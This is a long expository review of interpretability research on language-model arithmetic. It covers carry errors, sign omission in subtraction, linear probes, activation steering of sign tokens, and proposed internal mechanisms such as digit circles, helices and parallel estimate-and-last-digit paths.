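Multiplication also depends on carries, so it can test how general the noisy account is. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*, October 2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and applied the error formula to the results. For products of two two-digit numbers, the best fit for Qwen3.5-2B had a noise level of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, which means the curve fit worse than a flat line. Errors did not cluster near whole-number potentials.

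Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Random wrong digits would match in parity about 44% of the time. A digit that is off by one never matches, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be off by one. A carry that is wrong by 2 would preserve parity, but a noisy estimate should miss by 1 at least as often as by 2.

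The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. It also faded in the highest columns of long products, where 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that accumulated carry noise dominates there.

None of this refutes the noisy account of addition. A model that multiplies has to form products and add them before any carry arises, and the carry can be much larger than in addition. In 99 × 99, for example, one column produces a carry of 17. But the result means a noisy carry estimate can't be the general reason language models get arithmetic wrong.

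A network trained specifically to multiply behaved more like the addition models. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers on products of two four-digit numbers. The best one got 89% right when spaces separated the digits, and its errors were almost always off by one. It represented the carry into a column as a position on a ring, so neighbouring carries had similar activations.

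Satariyan and colleagues point out that such errors have two possible causes. The network could get the carry wrong by one, or it could get the carry right but output a neighbouring digit, because it also arranges the digits 0 to 9 in a circle. Their interventions could not fully separate the two causes. They swapped activations between problems with the same column sum, so the change in the output could come from the carry or from the column's total with the carry included. They propose using pairs of problems whose column sums end in different digits, which would separate the carry from the total.

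## Testing subtraction with negative results

A missed carry usually changes a digit by 1, while a missing minus sign turns −5 into 5. In November 2025, Jobanputra and colleagues tested base models on subtraction and found that most almost never gave a fully correct answer when the result was negative.

### Eight base models on small numbers

The test covered two sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama-3, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the main experiment, every number had to fit into one token. The Llama-3 and OLMo-2 tokenisers have a token for each number from 0 to 999, so these models got 2,000 random problems. The Gemma-2 and Qwen3 tokenisers split numbers into single digits, so these models got only single-digit problems. There are 90 of these with two different digits, and the larger digit comes first in half of them.

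Each model received every problem in five wordings, all of which asked for the answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The base models generated the most probable token at each step, up to a limit of 20 tokens.

Most of the models were nearly perfect at addition. On subtraction, Qwen3-8B scored about 57% and OLMo-2-32B about 56%. A model would score just above half if it got positive results right and negative results wrong. Splitting the problems by the sign of the result confirmed this pattern. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-70B were nearly perfect on positive results and scored below 5% on negative ones. Seven of the eight models scored below 15% on negative results, while Qwen3-14B scored 64%.

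The 57% score for Qwen3-8B apparently includes the ten problems with two equal digits, such as 4 − 4, which Jobanputra and colleagues state that they left out. Without those problems, the score can't exceed 52%, because half the results are negative and the model got only 4.4% of those right. Adding the ten problems gives exactly 57% if the model got all of them and all the problems with positive results right.

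Jobanputra and colleagues also rewrote each problem from a − b to −b + a, so that 3 − 8 became −8 + 3. The results showed the same gap between positive and negative answers. A model that copied the opening minus sign into its answer would have got the sign right on every problem with a negative result, so the models weren't doing that. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in producing a negative answer, whichever way the problem is written.

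Another experiment used longer numbers, up to three tokens each. Accuracy fell for both operations, but subtraction was still harder than addition, negative results were still harder than positive ones, and the models still left out minus signs. This experiment matters most for Gemma-2 and Qwen3, because 45 single-digit problems with negative results can't show whether a model has the same trouble with numbers in general.

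### Wrong magnitudes and missing signs

Jobanputra and colleagues describe the typical error as a correct magnitude without its minus sign. To check this, they rescored the negative-result problems, ignoring the sign. They also repeated the test with solved examples before each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no examples and with five.

| Base model | No examples, sign required | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples, sign required | Five examples, sign ignored |
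|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 |

When the prompt contains no examples, only the OLMo-2 models fit the description of getting the magnitude right but omitting the minus sign. Missing signs make up about 95% of their errors. Five of the eight models got the magnitude right less than half the time. Gemma-2-9B gave 225 answers to problems with negative results (45 problems in five wordings). Three were correct, 53 lacked only the sign, and the other 169 had the wrong magnitude or no usable number.

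Many of these other errors probably come from the prompts. Gemma-2-9B did poorly even on single-digit addition in this test, yet it rarely got the first digit wrong on the three-digit sums in the lookahead study. A model that can add three-digit numbers should be able to add 3 + 4, so something about the wording or the boxed answer must have caused the errors. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-27B was nearly perfect on positive results with the same wordings and still got the magnitude right on only a third of the negative ones.

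The results with five examples are much better evidence of sign omission. The examples taught the models what kind of answer to give, and all eight now got the magnitude right at least 87% of the time, but most still left out the minus sign. Gemma-2-9B gave the right magnitude in 215 of 225 answers and the right sign in none of them. Missing signs alone account for 79% to 99% of each model's remaining errors.

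Qwen3-14B got worse as the number of examples rose:

| Solved examples | Fully correct | Correct magnitude | Share of correct magnitudes with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.4% | 72.4% | 89% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 80.4% | 77% |
| 5 | 55.1% | 90.7% | 61% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 88.9% | 17% |

This model can clearly produce negative answers, but the examples seem to have made it less likely to do so. That would make sense if most of the examples had positive answers, since a base model continues the pattern in its prompt. Jobanputra and colleagues don't state whether any of the examples had negative answers. The examples had the opposite effect on Llama-3-8B, where the share of answers with the correct magnitude that also had a minus sign rose from 24% without examples to 36% with five.

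An older result suggests that the content of the examples could matter a great deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that this base model got 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right after seeing solved examples. The answers could be negative, and if about half were, GPT-3 got at most about 2% of the negative ones wrong. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives its score without examples as 58.0%, close to the newer models' 56% and 57%. The survey doesn't break the score down by sign, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Still, GPT-3's score with examples shows that they can be enough to get a base model to write minus signs.

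### The instruction-tuned versions

Jobanputra and colleagues gave the same problems, without examples, to the instruction-tuned versions of all eight models. When the answer was negative, both Gemma-2 models and both Qwen3 models scored 100%, Llama-3-70B scored 99.9%, OLMo-2-13B 99.5%, Llama-3-8B 91.4%, and OLMo-2-32B 88.3%.

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens and the base models only 20. The prompts asked for just the answer, but the tuned models may still have written out some working first. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the higher token limit rather than the training.

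### What a probe for the sign can read

A base model that writes 5 for 3 − 8 may have failed to compute that the result is negative, or it may have computed this but left out the minus sign. To find out which, Jobanputra and colleagues used linear probes on the final layer of three base models to predict whether the result of a subtraction was positive or negative. For single-token numbers, the probes were right 100% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B. With longer numbers, accuracy was still above 99% for all three. Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models represent the sign internally but often fail to output it.

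The probes may have detected only which number is larger. That would give the same score, because a − b is negative exactly when a is smaller than b. The network might not have compared the numbers at all. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that a linear probe can recover a number's value from a model's activations. If both values are present where the answer begins, a linear probe can do the subtraction itself. The paper probed subtraction only with the larger number first, so it provides no evidence about negative results.

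The single-digit test also has only 90 problems, so a probe on thousands of activations could memorize each one. If the same problem appeared in both the probe's training and test sets with different wording, a perfect score would mean very little. The high accuracy on longer numbers makes this less of a worry.

Models often answer a comparison incorrectly even when a probe can read the correct answer from their activations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Given one solved example, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time. Linear probes on the same models identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Two of the models nearly always chose the second number, regardless of the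 values.

The magnitudes suggest that some models use the comparison, which a probe can't show. A digit-by-digit method gets the magnitude of a negative result right only if it reverses the subtraction. OLMo-2-13B got 95.6% of these magnitudes right on numbers up to 999, so it must somehow take account of which number is larger. A network could still do this and lose the sign, for example if it sorted the two numbers and subtracted the smaller from the larger without recording which came first. The probes suggest that at least the three models Jobanputra and colleagues probed do record the order, but OLMo-2 was not one of them.

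### Separating the sign from the order of the numbers

A researcher could rule out the simplest alternative without changing any activations, by testing the probe on other problems with the same two numbers:

| Problem | Result | Is the first number smaller? | Is the result negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − 9 | −7 | yes | yes |
| 9 − 2 | 7 | no | no |
| 2 + 9 | 11 | yes | no |
| −9 + 2 | −7 | no | yes |

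The last two columns agree on the first two problems, which are the kind the probes had to classify, but disagree on the other two. If a probe trained only on subtractions like the first two then labelled 2 + 9 as negative, it would be detecting the order of the numbers rather than the sign of the result.

Training a second probe on the sign the model writes would also help. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used similar probes for digits, on a mixture of 800 additions and 800 subtractions, and could recover both the correct answer and the model's answer. When a base model leaves out the minus sign, comparing the two sign probes layer by layer could show where their predictions start to differ.

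The next step would be to push the activations of a middle layer further in the direction that the probe associates with a negative result while a base model processes 2 − 9. The researcher would then measure the score of the minus sign relative to that of the digit 7, the two plausible ways to begin the answer. If the minus sign's relative score rises, later layers respond to this signal, and it was just too weak in the unaltered model. If strong pushes at several layers make no difference, the model probably doesn't use this signal to write the sign.

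The same push on 2 + 9 should not produce a minus sign, and pushes of equal size in random directions should have little effect. The reverse experiment needs a model that normally writes the minus sign, such as an instruction-tuned version. Pushing 2 − 9 towards a positive result should remove the minus sign and leave the 7.

Jobanputra and colleagues placed their probes at the final layer, where the effect on the output is easy to calculate. After that layer, the activations are only rescaled and multiplied by a fixed set of output weights to give a score for each token. Comparing the probe's direction with the weights for the minus sign and for the digits would show how much that direction favours a minus sign. The information could be perfectly readable but lie in a direction that hardly affects whether the model outputs a minus sign or a digit.

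### Sign errors in longer mathematical answers

Researchers have already tried such interventions on a different kind of sign error. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (November 2026), Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar examined answers in which a model writes out a long calculation and gets one sign wrong. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B had to compute the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, which involves adding and subtracting products. It got every product right but wrote a minus instead of a plus, so its answer was 323 instead of 83.

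Agarwal and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models to work through 11,675 determinants and 6,470 integrals, showing every step. The integrals required integration by parts, a calculus rule whose formula contains a minus sign. The researchers kept the wrong answers in which the first wrong value had the correct magnitude but the wrong sign. This left 1,528 errors, which they compared with 1,725 correctly written signs from other answers. They used 1,000 of these cases to choose layers and settings, and the remaining 2,253 to test predictions they had fixed in advance.

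They then replayed each answer up to the token before the sign and measured, at each layer, how far the logit of the sign the model wrote was above that of the opposite sign. A logit is the raw score that a network gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Among errors where the written sign had a clear final lead, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Correct signs mostly behaved the same way, except in Gemma-3-27B's determinants, where many were settled early.

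#### Removing minus signs

To change the signs, Agarwal and colleagues computed the direction in activation space that raises the score of a minus sign and lowers that of a plus sign. At two late layers of each model, they subtracted three times the activations' component along this direction. Subtracting the component once would remove it, so subtracting it three times reverses it and doubles its size, which favors a plus sign. The table gives the number of minus signs that changed.

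| Model | Wrong minus, determinants | Wrong minus, integrals | Correct minus, determinants | Correct minus, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 64 of 175 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 86 of 114 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 50 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |

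In four models the method changed many wrong minus signs, but it also changed many correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost nearly all its correct minus signs and kept all its correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents a minus sign, whether or not it is correct. Random directions of the same size changed almost nothing, but this is a weak comparison because the chosen direction comes straight from the output weights for the two signs, and a random direction would hardly affect the choice between them.

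Agarwal and colleagues also tried replacing a late layer's activations in a wrong answer with the average from correct answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed 27 of 189 signs at one layer. The number fell to 8 when they averaged only correct answers with the same written sign as the wrong one, so most of the apparent repair had come from mixing in activations from answers with the opposite sign. They found nothing in the correct answers' activations at these layers that could fix a wrong answer.

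#### Why Phi-4 did not respond

The late layers of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, favoured the written sign at least as consistently as those of the other models, yet the intervention changed almost none of its signs. The intervention reduced the lead of the wrong minus sign by an average of 8.8 logits on determinants and 14.9 on integrals, but the leads were very large to begin with. In the first batch of determinants, the median lead was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one in favour of the wrong sign over the right one.

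The preference also came from about 15 layers, and replacing the output of all 15 with an average reduced the lead by only 1.3 logits. A push at a single layer, at four times the standard maximum strength, changed 12 of 57 signs on determinants and 29 of 40 on integrals. Agarwal and colleagues predicted before the held-out test that Phi-4 would resist the standard push. Across all the models, 23 of their 29 scored predictions held.

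In the proposed intervention on base models, a push towards a negative result might fail to produce a minus sign because the model doesn't use the signal, or because it uses the signal but starts with too strong a preference for a digit. The researcher can tell these cases apart by measuring the change in the scores, but not by counting changed answers. A push that produces a minus sign in 2 − 9 might also produce one in 9 − 2, so the researcher has to test both.

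#### A preference for minus over plus

The errors that Agarwal and colleagues collected were mostly the opposite of sign omission. Models wrongly wrote a minus sign 1,037 times and a plus sign 491 times, although Gemma-3-27B wrongly wrote plus more often than minus. In the base version of Qwen-2.5-72B, one late layer pushed the output towards minus even when the text had a plus. Instruction tuning strengthened this existing tendency.

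Base models can favour minus signs over plus signs and still leave minus signs out, so the two findings are consistent. Agarwal and colleagues measured the preference for minus over plus. But when a model starts a direct answer to 3 − 8, the main alternative to a minus sign is a digit, because people write 5 and almost never +5. A model can therefore give minus a much higher probability than plus, and a digit a higher probability than either.

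The study also included 48 plain subtractions, such as 476 − 675, of which 25 had negative results. The prompt told the models to show all the steps and write the final answer with its sign. The sign was right in 237 of 240 answers. Sign omission practically disappears on numbers of this size when models are instruction-tuned, have room to write out their working and are explicitly reminded to include the sign, but the test can't separate the effects of these three conditions.

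### Why base models leave out the sign

Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning helps because it supplies examples with negative answers. They found subtractions with the smaller number first in all three collections of OLMo-2 tuning data they checked. This fits the results, but they did not compare models trained with and without those examples.

Negative results may also be rare in the text that base models learn from, though nobody has counted them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a search of GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions from the model's test. The search found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. Written-out subtractions may therefore be rarer than additions, but the numbers are small and the search did not separate negative from positive results. GPT-3's high score when given examples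 shows that a base model can learn enough from such text to write minus signs when the context requires them.

The wording of the problems could also be responsible for the missing signs. In ordinary English, the difference between 3 and 8 is 5. In three of their five wordings, Jobanputra and colleagues told the model to compute, find or perform the "difference". The published templates put this word between the two numbers, where the minus sign would normally be, though that may only be shorthand. A base model that took the word in its everyday sense would give the observed answer, the right magnitude without a sign. The −b + a problems might count against this explanation, but the published templates don't cover them. The instruction-tuned models usually wrote the sign in response to the same wordings, so the wordings don't force the everyday reading, but they could still encourage it in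 a model that hasn't learned to treat such prompts as exam questions.

The third explanation, that the model has the sign but doesn't write it, is compatible with both of the others. A model might compare the numbers correctly and still start with a digit because answers in its training text usually do, or because the prompt seems to call for an unsigned difference. When Yuchi and colleagues studied similar comparisons, fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the seven open models from 57% to 92%. This would be expected if training mainly had to connect existing information to the answer, but training could also have improved the comparison itself.

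Sign omission is therefore well established for these base models, at least when they are given solved examples, but its cause is still unknown. The most useful next experiment would vary the wording and signs of the examples and keep everything else the same. It would be simple and wouldn't require access to activations.

### How to test sign and magnitude separately

A single accuracy score can't distinguish a missing sign from a failed subtraction. For 325 − 456 = −131, a tester could sort the answers like this:

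| Answer | Sign | Magnitude | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −131 | right | right | none |
| 131 | missing | right | sign omission |
| 869 | missing | wrong | borrowed past the leftmost column |
| −869 | right | wrong | found the sign but didn't reverse the subtraction |
| −141 | right | wrong | mistake in one digit |
| 781 | missing | wrong | added instead of subtracting |

The problems need to be chosen carefully because different errors can produce the same answer. For 3 − 8, a model that borrowed from a column that doesn't exist would compute 13 − 8 = 5, which is also the answer it would give if it omitted the minus sign from −5. The same happens whenever two single-digit numbers differ by 5, as they do in 5 of the 45 single-digit problems with negative results. With two-digit numbers the difference to avoid is 50, and with three-digit numbers it is 500.

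Every pair of numbers should appear in both orders, since a model that put a minus sign in front of every answer would get all the negative results' signs right. As in the paired test for carries, the tester can add two scores: the share of negative results that the model writes with a minus sign and the share of positive results that it writes without one. The total is 2 for a model that gets every sign right and about 1 for a model whose signs are unrelated to the numbers. The tester should count answers without a number separately.

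Random numbers make the sign too easy to determine. Two random three-digit numbers have different first digits about 90% of the time, so a model that compared only those digits would usually get the sign right. At least one of the small arithmetic networks described earlier began with an estimate of this kind. The test should include equal numbers of problems in which the first differing digit is in the hundreds, tens or units place, such as 325 − 456, 325 − 356 and 325 − 329.

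To separate the explanations for sign omission, the same problems should appear under several conditions:

- **Wording:** in symbols ("325 - 456 ="), with the word "minus", and as a "difference".
- **Examples:** none, a set with only positive answers, and a set in which half the answers are negative.
- **Length:** the same limit for base and instruction-tuned models, short enough to prevent written working.

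If minus signs appear once the word "difference" is removed from the prompt, the wording was the problem. If they appear only after examples with negative answers, the model can produce them but defaults to positive answers. If they are missing in every condition but the magnitudes are right, the model has a more serious difficulty turning its comparison of the two numbers into a sign.

The grading program should accept a hyphen, a true minus sign and the word "negative", with or without a space before the number. For a downloadable model, the tester should also record the probabilities of the minus sign and of the first digit. If the probability of a minus sign is 30% for 325 − 456 and 1% for 456 − 325, information about the sign reaches the output, even though the most probable answer starts with a digit both times.

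## Looking inside the model for the method it uses

Different methods can produce the same answers, so testing answers alone may not identify the one a model uses. Since 2024, several groups have traced the calculation inside models, mostly on sums the models get right. They describe the method in very different ways, as a collection of simple rules, a clock, a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit, or a separate group of neurons for each digit. Most studied only answers that fit in one token, so the model never had to write one digit before working out the next.

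### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 - 68 =" and traced only the problems the models answered correctly.

Researchers intervened on one component at a time to find the parts that mattered. A few attention heads in Llama-3-8B copied the two numbers and the operation sign to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these blocks were enough to get the right answers.

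Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. Others respond to an even number, a result with a particular remainder, or two equal numbers.

Weak preferences like these can add up to an exact answer. For 226 − 68 = 158, a hypothetical second neuron might favour results ending in 8, and a hypothetical third might favour results between 120 and 165. The first two together favour 158, 168 and 178, and the third favours only 158 of these. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

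The researchers labelled a neuron with a pattern if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems that fit the pattern. This method labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons with one label lowered accuracy on matching problems from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Accuracy fell further when the neurons switched off were chosen to match a particular problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

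The model's mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of relevant neurons. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct token slightly less total support.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. There is strong evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but that alone doesn't rule out an algorithm, because a network that added perfectly would also need neurons that respond to parts of the answer, such as its last digit. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern, which is better evidence that the models use a patchwork of heuristics.

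### Digits on a circle

To add numbers, a model must first store them in some form. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B store each digit as a position on a circle. Neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0.

They trained probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. From the third layer onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for the digits in other number bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and probes for the whole value at once were right less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama, because any number up to 999 is a single token in its input, with no separate digits.

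To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and turned one digit halfway round its circle. Turning the tens digit should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% of the time when they turned the tens digit and 15% of the time for each of the other two. About half of all answers were at least close to the target. A random guess would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly affect the answer. But the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also keeps the digits in another form, or had already passed on some of the information before the change.

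Levy and Geva began by observing that when Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They suggest that the model handles digits separately and sometimes gets one wrong. A wrong carry can also cause such errors. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the units add up to 23, and carrying 1 instead of 2 gives 823. But a wrong carry can't explain 633, another error they describe as typical, because the hundreds digit is 2 too low and the tens carry only 1.

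### A helix and a clock

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a way to store numbers that makes them easy to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In this account, the model gives each number a a position on a straight line and on four circles. A full turn of the circles takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On a circle with period T, the coordinates of a are

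cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The line and the circles together form a generalised helix with nine coordinates. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the last two digits.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. Here is 36 + 59 on two of the circles:

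| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

This method has no separate carrying step, because adding the units just turns the large circle a little further. To give the answer alone, the large circle would have to be very precise, since neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If the small circle gives the last digit, the large one only has to be accurate to within 18 degrees, or five numbers.

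To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem given to GPT-J, then inserted the helix version of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 logits. Inserting the full original activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting a general-purpose compression of them raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses.

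They also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later blocks turn it into the answer token.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines the two helices with an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation. They identified only what goes into the addition and what comes out, so the clock is still partly a hypothesis. It is also best documented in GPT-J, which gets almost one in five of these sums wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix of the sum had less influence on the answer.

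### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They found two paths that run in parallel:

| | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
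| Input | one number is near 36, the other near 60 | one number ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The last-digit path works like a memorised table of single-digit sums. Combining the two results gives 95, because 95 is 3 away from 92 and the next-closest candidate, 85, is 7 away.

If the model chooses the candidate closest to the rough estimate, it will be right whenever that estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, where the last digit is right but the tens digit is 1 too low. This looks like a missed carry, although neither path contains a carrying step. The researchers traced a correct answer, so this failure is only a prediction from the mechanism. It resembles the noisy carry estimate proposed for long sums.

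When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced that prompt too and found the same features as before. A model's explanation of a direct answer is therefore poor evidence of its method.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. The model can thus use the same small addition table in many settings, as one would expect if the table were part of a general procedure.

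### Separate neurons for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that handle one column of a sum. They recorded activations on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, none of which needed a carry or a borrow. They scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 probably handles the units column, because all three sums have 7 + 1 there.

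High-scoring neurons formed a group for each column. The researchers then replaced one group's activations with those from another problem, as in the earlier example where 578 became 573. The table shows how often this changed exactly the intended digit:

| Model | Add, units | Add, tens | Add, hundreds | Subtract, units | Subtract, tens | Subtract, hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
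| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

All three models write a three-digit answer as one token, so the output format doesn't force them to treat the digits separately. The replacements often failed, particularly in the largest model, but when they shifted probability to another answer, it was mostly the intended one. This is good evidence that the models process digits separately, though the groups probably leave out part of the mechanism.

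Carries appear to be part of what is missing. As Llama-3-8B computed 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry. If those activations also transferred the carry, the answer should become 582. Instead, the answer that gained the most probability was of the form 572, with the new units digit but no carry. The tens neurons behaved similarly.

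Baeumel and colleagues suggest that separate mechanisms handle carries in this model, but their selection method favours that result. They chose the neurons using only sums without carries, so they would have missed any neuron that did nothing but signal a carry, because its activity would have been the same on all of those sums.

### The carry intervention in Gemma-2-9B

Gemma-2-9B writes one digit at a time. Just before the model began a three-digit answer, the same search found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens digit in layers 28 to 31, and none for the units digit. The tens neurons may supply the carry into the hundreds.

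In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs of sums. In their example, the model receives 347 + 231 = 578 while its tens neurons take their activations from 347 + 482 = 829. The tens in the second sum add up to 12 and produce a carry. If the tens neurons supply the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6.

The probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit, which an extra carry would produce, rose by 48.8. The hundreds digit of the second sum is 8, so the neurons weren't copying the first digit of the other answer. This is strong evidence that the model uses the next column to decide whether to carry.

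Baeumel and colleagues also present the result as evidence that the lookahead stops there, but the experiment didn't test that. The tens add up to 7 in one sum and 12 in the other, so the tens alone determine whether there is a carry. A model that used every column would respond to the replacement in the same way, as would a model with a noisy carry estimate, whose carry potential would rise from 0.78 to about 1.29.

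The absence of a units group doesn't settle the question either. The researchers again selected neurons on sums without carries, where the units can't affect the first digit, so they would have missed any neuron that becomes active only when the units carry. In a continuous estimate, the units would count a tenth as much as the tens, so their effect on any one neuron could easily be too small to meet the selection threshold. Gemma-2-9B's scores on the carry sets already suggested that the model uses some information about the units when it computes the first digit.

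The tens neurons responded differently to different digit pairs even on sums where no column carried, so they must encode more than whether there is a carry. They may represent how close the tens are to producing a carry, or the model may already be preparing the next digit.

A researcher could test for longer lookahead with pairs such as 347 + 252 = 599 and 347 + 255 = 602, where changing only a units digit changes the first digit of the answer. They could first look for neurons whose activations differ between the two problems in many such pairs just before the model writes the first digit, then swap those activations between the problems in new pairs. If the first digit changed as predicted, the model would be using information from two columns away.

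At this step, Llama-3-8B has to produce the tens digit itself, while Gemma uses the tens only for their effect on the hundreds. This difference may explain why replacing the tens neurons in Llama did not also transfer a carry, which seems to contradict the Gemma result.

### When the answer takes shape

Other researchers have followed the calculation layer by layer. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and describes four stages:

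- **Structure:** by layer 14, a probe could distinguish a + b, b + a and a + a, even for numbers longer than those it was trained on.
- **Calculation:** the carries and the total became readable between about layers 14 and 19.
- **Digits:** the separate digits of the total became reliably readable only after about layer 25.
- **Output:** the correct answer first became the most probable token between layers 23 and 31, most often in layer 30.

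The third stage may be partly a product of the tests. For the total, Yan used ranges of ten consecutive values, such as 500 to 509. If each probe covered one range, as the separate results suggest, it only had to identify the last digit. That is one of the digits that supposedly appear much later. The probes for totals also had 4,000 examples per range, while those for digits had 1,000 examples in all. The digit probes could have needed a clearer signal simply because they had less data.

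The high accuracy for carries doesn't show a long lookahead, because Llama writes all three digits at once and Yan did not test cascading carries separately.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used early decoding, which applies the model's output weights after each block as if the network ended there. Yan had used it for the output stage. They mainly studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. It got 97% of additions right when the numbers and results were at most 99, and 79% when the limit was 520.

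In this model too, attention blocks brought in the numbers and MLP blocks combined them. The correct answer began to emerge around layer 26 of 44 for small sums and between layers 35 and 40 for larger ones. For the larger sums, the predictions were roughly the right size by layer 28, well before the exact answer emerged. That order would fit the model making a rough estimate and refining it later, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a decoded prediction doesn't show which calculation produced it.

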